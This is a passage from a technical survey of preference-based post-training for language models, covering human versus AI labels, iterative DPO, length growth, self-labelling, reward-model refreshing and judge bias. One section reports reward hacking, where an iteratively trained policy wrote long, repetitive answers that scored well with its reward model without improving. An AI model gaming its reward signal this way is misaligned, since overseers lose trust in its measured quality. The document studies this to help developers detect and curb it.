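Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels for 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. The gains also depended heavily on giving human labels extra weight and excluding uncertain pairs. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with both and 75.8% with neither.

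At $0.67 each, human labels would cost about $108,000 for all 161,000 HH-RLHF pairs and $6,500 for 6% of them. This saving is probably overstated. Xu and colleagues took their "human" labels from the corrected datasets instead of hiring annotators. A reward model trained on every human label had already reversed a fifth or a quarter of the labels in those datasets. A developer starting without human labels couldn't make that correction, so new labels would be noisier and harder for a reward model to learn.

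The same idea also works with two automatic sources. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, Xu et al. (2025) send an expensive AI judge only the pairs on which a reward model is uncertain. This worked better than sending random pairs at the same cost.

Developers can also choose carefully which pairs to create. Because new answers are cheap and human labels are not, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many answers per prompt and using the labelling budget on the most informative pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also argues for using extra computation to select pairs. In its experiments, a reward model trained on human preferences replaces the annotators in labelling new answers from the policy. Given how well random selection did in the tests by Oh and colleagues, a developer should first compare any such method with a random sample.

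### What only people can supply

Even a developer who trains only on AI labels needs some human labels to check the judge. If a judge agrees with people on 75% of 300 pairs, its true agreement rate is probably within five points of that. This rate is only meaningful when compared with how often people agree with each other, which is about 63% on HH-RLHF. A judge that matches individual annotators 63% of the time on that dataset may therefore be doing as well as a person.

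Human labels can also guide the judge directly. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues put human-labeled examples in the judges' prompts. They had the judges compare answers instead of scoring them, because people and models would have struggled to apply the same scoring standard.

In expert subjects, the judge may lack the expertise to identify the better answer. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model prompted to act as a specialist predicts real specialists' preferences. They also note that leading AI companies were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025.

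Human labels are hardest to replace when groups of people want different things. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) had five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters label existing preference pairs. The largest model matched 89.9% of GPT-4's labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, but none of the five matched more than about 51% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. Those human labels are noisy, but noise alone doesn't explain the low agreement, because a probe on the models' internal activations reached 57% to 62% after training on 500 of them.

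Standard preference training may make a model a worse judge for some groups. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. In pretrained models, the average activations for chosen and rejected answers were clearly different. After the developers' usual fine-tuning, this difference was much smaller or absent on PRISM but larger on standard preference datasets.

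One solution is to collect up to 500 labels from the target group, train a probe on them, and use the probe to label 50,000 more pairs for DPO. On HH-RLHF, this beat DPO on the 500 labels alone for four of the five models. The policy trained on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6% with Qwen3 14B, but won 27.6% and lost 30.4% with Qwen3 0.6B.

DPO on 2,500 human labels beat DPO on the probe's 50,000 labels for every model, although the probe's labels usually did better than 1,000 human ones. On PRISM, the probe-trained policies matched or beat policies trained on all the human labels in most tests. However, Galatolo and Beloucif measured only how closely the answers resembled the ones people had chosen, and couldn't ask the original groups which policy they preferred.

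## What do further rounds of training add?

A single round of DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, but the policy's answers change during training. Iterative training repeats the cycle of sampling, labelling and training so that each round's pairs come from the latest policy. Because every round needs new labels, developers usually get them from a reward model, an AI judge or a program rather than from people.

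### The iterative algorithm

A typical round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a new batch.
2. The reward source scores or ranks the answers.
3. The developer builds pairs from them, often the best answer against the worst. Some recipes add a stronger model's answers or replay pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO.
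5. The trained policy becomes the current policy, and the next round begins.

The developer also has to decide what happens to the reference model, which DPO uses to measure the policy's drift. It can stay the same throughout, or the developer can reset it to the current policy at the start of each round. With a reset, the penalty covers only the drift within one round. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after T rounds is proportional to

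π₀(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y) / β).

If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, T rounds of training have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by T. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often, one of them is better by a reward gap of 0.1, and β is 0.1. After one round, the policy chooses the better one 73% of the time, and after three rounds with resets, 95% of the time. If the reference never changes, the optimum stays at 73%, and further rounds can only bring the policy closer to it.

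A reset also returns every implicit reward to zero, so each pair starts the round with a gradient weight of 0.5. This removes the extra weight that wrong labels gain late in a long run. But the loss no longer ties the policy to the original model.

### How quickly do pairs go out of date?

Suppose the first round of training cuts how often a policy gives a badly wrong answer to a prompt from 10% to 0.1%. More training on the same pair can then prevent at most one bad answer in a thousand, and it doesn't help the policy choose between the two decent answers it now writes most often. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) saw this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. After the first pass over the initial set of pairs, further passes brought no significant gain, but training on pairs built from the model's newer answers did.

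In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supplied new answers during DPO. In offline training, the starting model writes all the answers. In online training, the current policy writes new answers before every parameter update. In semi-online training, a copy of the policy writes the answers, and the developers refresh that copy only every few updates.

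A program checked the mathematics answers, and Athene-RM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, picked the best and worst chat responses. GPT-4o evaluated the chat results in the table.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
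| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answers made a large difference, but refreshing them at every update was mostly unnecessary. The main exception is the Arena-Hard score of the run with 10 updates between refreshes, although that run came within two points of online DPO when an older GPT-4 was the evaluator. The chat experiments probably exaggerate the weakness of offline training, because they used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so the policy saw each prompt about 48 times.

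The better choice of reference model depended on the task. In mathematics, resetting the reference at each refresh kept training stable. Without a reset, the policy's answers sometimes became extremely short and its accuracy fell. Short answers were more likely to be correct at the start, so in an unstable run the policy could learn to give short answers instead of learning to solve problems. In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference throughout, and answers tended to grow longer.

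Online and semi-online training also made answers to mathematics problems less varied, as the policy's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated. This leaves fewer distinct answers to compare. Adding a loss term to preserve variety did not reliably solve the problem.

### Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization

Most developers use a few long rounds instead of frequent refreshes. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tests one such recipe, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024. Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments that same year, so the models are older than the paper.

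DNO trains toward a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are circular. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time meets the goal. In the theoretical version, each round rewards an answer according to how often it would beat the current policy's answers, and the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the goal. The practical version approximates this with ratings and ordinary DPO, and is not guaranteed to approach the goal.

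Tsai and colleagues split UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts into three parts, one per round. In each round, the policy wrote five answers to every prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six together from 0 to 6. The chosen answer had to score at least 5, and the rejected answer at least two points lower. A one-point gap was enough when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, in case GPT-4o favored its own answers. From the second round on, they also reused up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that. They reset the reference model at the start of every round.

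A repeat of the experiment used larger open-weight models as judges: Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama policy and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, again with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o labels | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 70B labels | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o labels | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
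| Start | 31.7 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 37.4 | 9.9 | 16.4 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, both policies improved in every round. Single-round DPO on UltraFeedback's original answers reached only 37.0 for Llama and 7.1 for Mistral, but those answers came from older models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rounds. Tsai and colleagues point out that to isolate it, they would have needed to train another policy on the first round's pairs alone, with the same number of updates.

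With open-weight judges, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral kept 82%. Llama gained almost nothing in the third round, and Mistral never improved on its first-round score. Against an older version of GPT-4, Llama kept only 45% of its gain with the open-weight judge, while the two Mistral policies finished level. The records don't show which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. The results therefore support replacing GPT-4o as the judge, but not necessarily as the author of the sixth answer.

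The teacher mattered less over time because Llama's own answers caught up with GPT-4o's in the ratings. In the first round, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.86 and Llama's averaged 3.28. By the third round, Llama's averaged slightly more than GPT-4o's, and 72% of the chosen answers were Llama's. Some of this shift may come from the different prompts in each round or from GPT-4o rating the answers relative to one another.

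Tsai and colleagues also tested the recipe with parts removed or changed. They ran these tests on Llama in a separate configuration, so the score for the full recipe differs from the one above.

| Variant after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
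| Teacher's answer always chosen | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Teacher's answer chosen only if rated higher, no other pairs | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No replay of earlier pairs | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled score by between 6 and 9 points. The run without replay began from a different model and scored 9.9 points lower than a matching run. Replaying old pairs may bring little new improvement but still be worthwhile, because it can stop the policy from returning to faults it has already unlearned. Tsai and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not check which faults came back.

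The raw win rate hardly changed when the developers removed the teacher's answers, so that variant's loss depends almost entirely on the statistical correction for length. The full procedure produced the longest answers in the table, and Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the correction works for answers of that length. The variant without replay also lost 3.5 points on the raw measure compared with its matching run, which makes the case for replay somewhat stronger.

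Each result comes from a single training run. The full procedure scored 45.3 in the main experiment and 43.9 in the ablations. A third implementation, which kept the same two-point margin but limited each round to 2,000 updates, scored 37.7, so differences of six points may reflect implementation details. GPT-4o was both teacher and evaluator in the main runs, so part of the gain may reflect a closer resemblance to GPT-4o.

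These rounds were much longer than the intervals in the semi-online experiments. At 32 pairs per update, the Mistral policy's first round with GPT-4o took about 2,000 updates, 20 times the longest interval that Lanchantin and colleagues tested. Their finding that semi-online training matches online training may not hold for rounds this long.

### Diminishing returns

Gains usually shrink after the first round. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds, using a third of UltraFeedback's prompts in each. The policy wrote five answers per prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. Rashidinejad and Tian compared DPO with their own method, POWER-DL, and also ran each method separately for one round on all the prompts.

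| Stage | DPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DPO, Arena-Hard | POWER-DL, AlpacaEval 2.0 | POWER-DL, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.4 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| Round 1 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 41.4 | 34.4 |
| Round 2 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Round 3 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| One round on all prompts | 44.2 | 38.4 | 49.0 | 41.5 |

DPO gained 6.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Its Arena-Hard scores flattened a round later.

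The last row suggests that the extra prompts, not the newer answers, account for much of the improvement. For both methods, one round on all the prompts did better on AlpacaEval than three rounds that each used a third of them, and about as well on Arena-Hard. The training settings may have differed, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives a developer with unused prompts a reason to try one larger round first. The chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues are very different because they reused 1,000 prompts many times.

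POWER-DL kept improving in the third round, so the prompts and the reward source still contained useful information. Rashidinejad and Tian designed it to handle answers that appear in too few comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of comparisons. DPO therefore raises the probability of a poor answer that happens to win its only comparison, and lowers the probability of a good answer that loses its only one. POWER-DL divides log-probabilities by answer length, adds a term that keeps the chosen answers probable, and adjusts the labels during training so that the policy changes little where comparisons are scarce.

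### Answers that grow with every round

If the reward source slightly prefers longer answers, length can build up over several rounds. Each round trains the policy to write longer answers, so the next set of samples starts from a higher average length. If the developer resets the reference model each round, the penalty for moving away from it applies only to the latest increase.

Liu and colleagues trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with ordinary iterative DPO, using labels from a 34-billion-parameter reward model. After three rounds, the policy's answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 57.6%, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. On Arena-Hard, it scored 18.1, below the 22.1 from DPO on the first set of pairs alone. The longer answers contained pointless repetition and needlessly complicated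 reasoning. This is reward hacking, since the policy scored well with the reward model without a matching improvement in its answers.

Liu and colleagues then added a length term to the DPO loss from the second round on:

L = −log σ( implicit reward of y⁺ − implicit reward of y⁻ + α · (length of y⁺ − length of y⁻) ).

With their setting of α = 0.02, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the gap. At the start of a round, when the implicit rewards are zero, this lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The policy therefore learns most from pairs whose chosen answer is shorter.

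With this term, the third-round answers averaged 2,045 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose to 50.5%. But the Arena-Hard score reached only 20.7, still below the result for the first set of pairs, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third.

Asking the judge to reward brevity may not stop answers from getting longer. In the DNO study, the rating instructions reserved the sixth point for answers that were both correct and concise, but the average answer still grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Keeping the original reference isn't a complete remedy either. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it in their chat experiments, and their answers also grew longer. They saved the policy at several points during training and selected a version by its reward after normalising for length. A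 developer can at least track average length after each round and stop when it rises faster than quality.

### When the policy labels its own answers

A policy can also produce its own labels, so training needs no outside reward source after the first round. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy generates answers and then scores them as the AI judge. Another method scores new answers by the implicit reward from an earlier round of DPO and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

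Both methods can reinforce the policy's errors. In the earlier example, a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. Once the policy has learned this preference, its implicit reward favours the longer answer every time, and training on the new labels strengthens the bias further. A separate reward model with the same bias would also favour the longer answer every time, but it wouldn't become more biased as the policy changed. Because the policy uses the same parameters to write and judge answers, it can also fail to detect its own mistakes.

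Implicit rewards are also less accurate than a separate reward model in at least one controlled test. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained both from the same starting model on the same dialogue pairs and treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct. The separate reward model was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

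The implicit reward could also memorise labels that the researchers had flipped at random, while the separate reward model could not. A reward model adds only a small scoring layer, whereas an implicit reward depends on the probability of every token in the answer. That flexibility makes it easier for the implicit reward to fit accidental features of individual pairs, and a policy that labels its own pairs would carry those errors into the next round.

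Self-labelling is safest when something outside the policy regularly checks the labels. A few hundred trusted pairs can reveal falling accuracy, and the length penalties described above can correct one known bias. Neither protects against a shared mistake that the trusted pairs don't cover.

### Can offline training give the same benefit?

Zhang and colleagues argue that iterative DPO owes part of its advantage to the separate reward model, not only to new answers. Their method, DP3O, transfers the reward model's judgments to the policy without sampling anything new. It first trains a reward model on the existing pairs and records p, the probability that the labelled winner really is better. The policy then learns from a mixture of this probability and the original label:

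target = α + (1 − α) · p.

Ordinary DPO always uses a target of 1. Suppose a label is wrong, the reward model gives p = 0.1, and α is 0.2. DP3O's target is then 0.28, so it treats the labelled loser as the likely winner. If the policy disagrees with the label by a gap of 2, ordinary DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.88, while DP3O gives it 0.16.

The controlled experiments used Pythia 2.8B and three rounds of iterative DPO. The reward model for the iterative runs was trained once on the original pairs and then kept fixed. Each win rate in the table is the average of two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen answers, both scored by the larger reward model.

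| Labels flipped in the original pairs | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

On clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but iterative DPO still leads by 4.7 points, so both the new answers and the reward model seem to matter. With larger models, DP3O also beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.5 for Mistral 7B, but that comparison does not include iterative DPO.

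With 45% of the labels flipped (last row), the reward model learned little about the true preferences, and every further round made the policy worse. Random errors in the original pairs partly cancel out in offline DPO, but a reward model trained on those pairs turns them into consistent errors. Picking the answers it scores highest and lowest probably selects for these errors. DP3O suffers less because an uncertain reward model gives it probabilities near one half instead of confident labels.

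### Refreshing the reward model

Even a reward model that starts out accurate can become less accurate as the policy changes. In the work described earlier, Razin and colleagues improved a reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers by including some of them in its training data. In iterative training, a developer can do this between rounds.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B. In each round, the current policy solved training problems, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, marked each step as right or wrong. These marks were used to update a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. An answer's overall score was that of its weakest step, so one serious mistake gave the whole answer a low score. The updated reward model then selected the pairs for the next round of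 DPO.

The policy's average over four mathematics tests rose from 56.7 to 62.7 after the first round and to 65.8 after the third. The reward model also became better at locating wrong steps. Each reward model update needed only about 7,500 queries to DeepSeek-V3. The main results include no run with a frozen reward model, so they don't show how much of the policy's later improvement came from these updates.

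In one round of DPO, Tu and colleagues also used known answers to correct the reward model. When a wrong solution received a high score, they made it the rejected half of a pair. The average was 64.0 with this correction, compared with 62.8 for the reward model alone and 63.0 for pairing correct and incorrect solutions at random. This rule targets the mistakes that a policy could exploit in the next round.

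### Checkable answers

Labels don't go out of date if a program can check the final answer. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 problems, using a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Its average over five harder tests rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Several models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning averaged 46.9 to 48.7. Answer length stayed roughly stable.

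Returns still diminish, because a pair needs both a correct and an incorrect solution. If the policy solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, eight independent attempts contain both kinds with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

This is 99% when q is 0.5, 57% when q is 0.9 and 15% when q is 0.98. Problems that are too hard drop out in the same way. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics problems in each batch. In the six-round run, progress nearly stopped after three rounds, so Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2 to get more varied solutions. The scores then rose further, but there was no run at a constant temperature for comparison, so it is unclear how much the change contributed.

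Training on checkable problems can also preserve abilities that decline when a chat reward model is the only source of reward. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, the policy's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics raised it to 57.3% and gave an Arena-Hard score of 57.1, compared with 50.4 for chat alone.

### What a round costs

Each round of DNO covered about 21,000 prompts and took 11 to 14 hours on four A100 GPUs. The policy took three to four hours to write five answers per prompt, GPT-4o took about two to rate them with parallel requests, and training took six to eight. Over the three rounds, the developers made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half of them to write the teacher's answers. An open-weight judge would avoid the rating fees but use more GPU time.

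The six-round mathematics run needed less compute. On four A800 GPUs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, and checking the answers took almost no compute. In the smaller experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, compared with 1.55 hours for DP3O and 0.92 hours for ordinary offline DPO.

Human labeling is much harder to repeat each round. Labeling one pair for each of the 21,000 prompts in a DNO round would cost about $7,700 at 36 cents per comparison, and training would have to wait for the annotators. Using fewer human labels to update a reward model spreads their cost over many more pairs.

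Semi-online training makes better use of the hardware than fully online training, though it doesn't reduce the number of answers generated. In fully online training, each update has to wait for new answers from the latest policy. With 10 updates between refreshes, the policy can generate answers for all 10 batches in parallel.

Developers may also be able to sample fewer answers per prompt. Tsai and colleagues tried sampling one answer from the policy instead of five, alongside the teacher's answer, which cut the number of pairs from about 68,500 to 6,700. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 44.9 with one answer and 43.9 with five. Each figure comes from a single run, but with about a tenth of the pairs, the smaller sample is worth testing before running a full-sized round.

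## Which source wins when the rest of the recipe is fixed?

To compare reward sources fairly, a developer has to train the same policy on the same prompts with the same settings and change only the labels. Viswanathan and colleagues came close to this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5 7B Instruct write two answers to each WildChat instruction, then trained it with DPO separately on labels from each of five sources. Two were reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model. The other three used Qwen2.5 72B to rate each answer on UltraFeedback's four aspects, give it one overall score, or grade it against a checklist.

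Later papers trained the same policy with DPO, each using labels from its own rubric judge. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used RubricRM, Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM, and Chen and colleagues used RightDiff. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used a judge with learned rubrics. The table combines their results. RubricRM's chat scores come from Chen and colleagues, and its other two scores come from *OpenRubrics*.

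| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four UltraFeedback aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
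| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| *Added by later papers:* | | | | | | |
| RubricRM 8B | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | | | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |
| Rubric-ARM 8B | 80.4 | 83.7 | | | | |
| RightDiff 4B | | | 53.8 | | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| RightDiff 8B | | | 56.4 | | 47.1 | 42.5 |

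The best source depends on what the developer wants the policy to do. Among the five original sources, Skywork's labels gave the best chat results but lowered the IFEval average. Checklists gave the best results on both tests of instruction following, but they improved the policy by only 0.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 5.3 for Skywork. A single overall score from the same judge made the policy worse on IFEval, InFoBench and both AlpacaEval measures.

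### What lies behind the reversals

IFEval's average combines strict and loose scores. Loose scoring makes minor corrections to an answer, such as removing asterisks or an opening line, before checking it. After training on Skywork's labels, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 75.0% to 75.8% under loose scoring but fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict scoring. The policy probably still followed most instructions but added formatting or remarks that broke the exact requirements. Checklists also helped mainly under loose scoring, raising the share to 77.3%, while the strict share barely changed, at 72.6%.

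Formatting doesn't explain all of Skywork's weakness. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met every content constraint fell from 60.0% to 52.8% with Skywork's labels and rose to 66.4% with checklists. Users who add conditions to open-ended questions would notice this difference, but it may not show up on AlpacaEval's general prompts.

One example from Viswanathan and colleagues suggests why the plain judge did so badly. Asked to write a sentence with "dense", the policy produced two good sentences. The plain judge gave both 100, the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6, and Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. A judge that gives full marks to most decent answers can rank only the pairs with an obvious fault. Skywork can rank nearly every pair, but some of its large score gaps reflect arbitrary preferences.

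This may also explain why a plain judge's labels beat Skywork's in AIR. The answers in AIR came from many models, so their quality varied more, and even a coarse judge could rank many of them. Viswanathan and colleagues used two answers from a policy that had already had preference training, and such answers are harder to tell apart. The judges and their prompts also differed, so this explanation remains untested.

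The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. For the reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in each model's own scores. Each source therefore influenced which pairs the policy trained on as well as how they were labelled. They also used a lower minimum learning rate for the UltraFeedback-style labels because it gave a slightly better policy.

### Later results are not a replication

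Chen and colleagues' figures for the five original sources are identical to those published in 2025. Their table therefore adds new methods to the old results without testing whether those results replicate. *Auto-Rubric* also reuses the earlier figures, and those in *OpenRubrics* match them almost exactly. If chance raised Skywork's score or lowered the checklist's in the original runs, every later comparison has the same error.

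The new methods may also have used a different selection rule. Rubric-ARM compares answers in pairs and gives no scores, so it can't rank pairs by score gap. Xu and colleagues instead kept the pairs on which it gave the same verdict with the answers in either order. A better policy could come from this filter, the labels, or both.

Each later paper tests its own method and reports it as the best on its main measures. On IFEval, RubricRM scored 79.5 against the checklist's 78.6, and Rubric-ARM later scored 80.4. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, *Auto-Rubric* reached 42.2 and RightDiff 42.5. This pattern could reflect steady progress, but it could also arise if researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Viswanathan and colleagues are a partial exception, since they reported that Skywork clearly beat their checklists on AlpacaEval.

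RightDiff 8B leads Skywork by 1.0 point on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but even a little extra tuning can produce a lead of that size. Suppose two methods are equally good, and repeated runs of either vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try five settings for their own method and only one for the baseline, their best result will be about 2.3 points higher than the baseline's on average.

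### When the evaluator is related to the labeller

Preference leakage occurs when the model that evaluates a policy is related to the model that produced the policy's training data. The policy can pick up features that its teacher tends to prefer, and a related evaluator then rewards those features as if they were quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured this by training two copies of a student model, each on data from a different teacher, and having both teachers compare the students.

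The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than it does on average across both judges. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers them in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the leakage score for the pair is 20%.

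| How the data source and the evaluator are related | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Leakage was strongest for the smallest student in each of the three model families tested at several sizes. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur often, such as format.

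With DPO, where GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. For two evenly matched policies, 5.2% means one judge would give a policy a 52.6% win rate and the other would give it 47.4%. That gap is still enough to decide a close comparison, although a win rate between two policies isn't on quite the same scale as a win rate against a fixed baseline.

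Much of the leakage comes from style and format. In a separate test with GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when it removed their format. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so telling a judge to ignore its own student is unlikely to work, and using an unrelated evaluator is simpler.

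A less obvious form of leakage could have affected the comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues. ArmoRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval's standard evaluator is GPT-4 Turbo. ArmoRM's labels may therefore reflect some of the evaluator's preferences, while labels from Qwen2.5 72B probably reflect fewer. Nobody has measured how much this helps explain why ArmoRM did better on AlpacaEval than on IFEval.

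Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both to supply the labels and to evaluate the results. Leakage from those labels can't account for their whole gain, because Llama 3.1 8B kept 62% of it in GPT-4o's evaluation when Llama 3.1 70B supplied the labels instead. The other 38% could be due to leakage, better labels or chance.

A judge can favour its own family even if it had no role in training. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 judge answers from all four families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. On that measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst.

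Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether a family's answers did better with a judge from the same family than with other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from Yi and 42.1% from the other three families, a 7.6-point advantage that Qwen matched. The average advantage over the four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0. Controlling for human judgments of quality didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family.

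As with labelling, family preference should matter less when every policy starts from the same model, as they do in the table of reward sources. It matters more when a developer compares policies from different families or treats a single win rate as an absolute measure of quality.

The same judges also depended heavily on order, naming a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Random guessing would produce 50%, so noise can't explain the result. Averaging the two verdicts removes the position bias but turns all these pairs into ties, which can hide a real difference between policies.

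### Length, style and broken benchmarks

Correcting for length can change which source wins. Checklists beat the UltraFeedback-style ratings by 2.5 points on raw AlpacaEval but trail them by 1.6 after the correction. RubricRM leads Skywork by 2.2 points before the correction and trails by 0.2 after it. *RubricArmor* (2026) found a similar reversal with GRPO on Qwen2.5 7B, where a rival rubric method had higher raw win rates but RubricArmor led after correction for length and style.

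On Arena-Hard, Skywork's improvement over the original policy grows from 3.8 points to 7.5 under style control, because Skywork's score falls by 4.8 points and the original policy's falls by 8.5. *Auto-Rubric* notes Skywork's drop and suggests that Skywork's labels reward verbosity. AlpacaEval supports this suspicion better than Arena-Hard does, because Skywork's improvement there shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.3 after correction.

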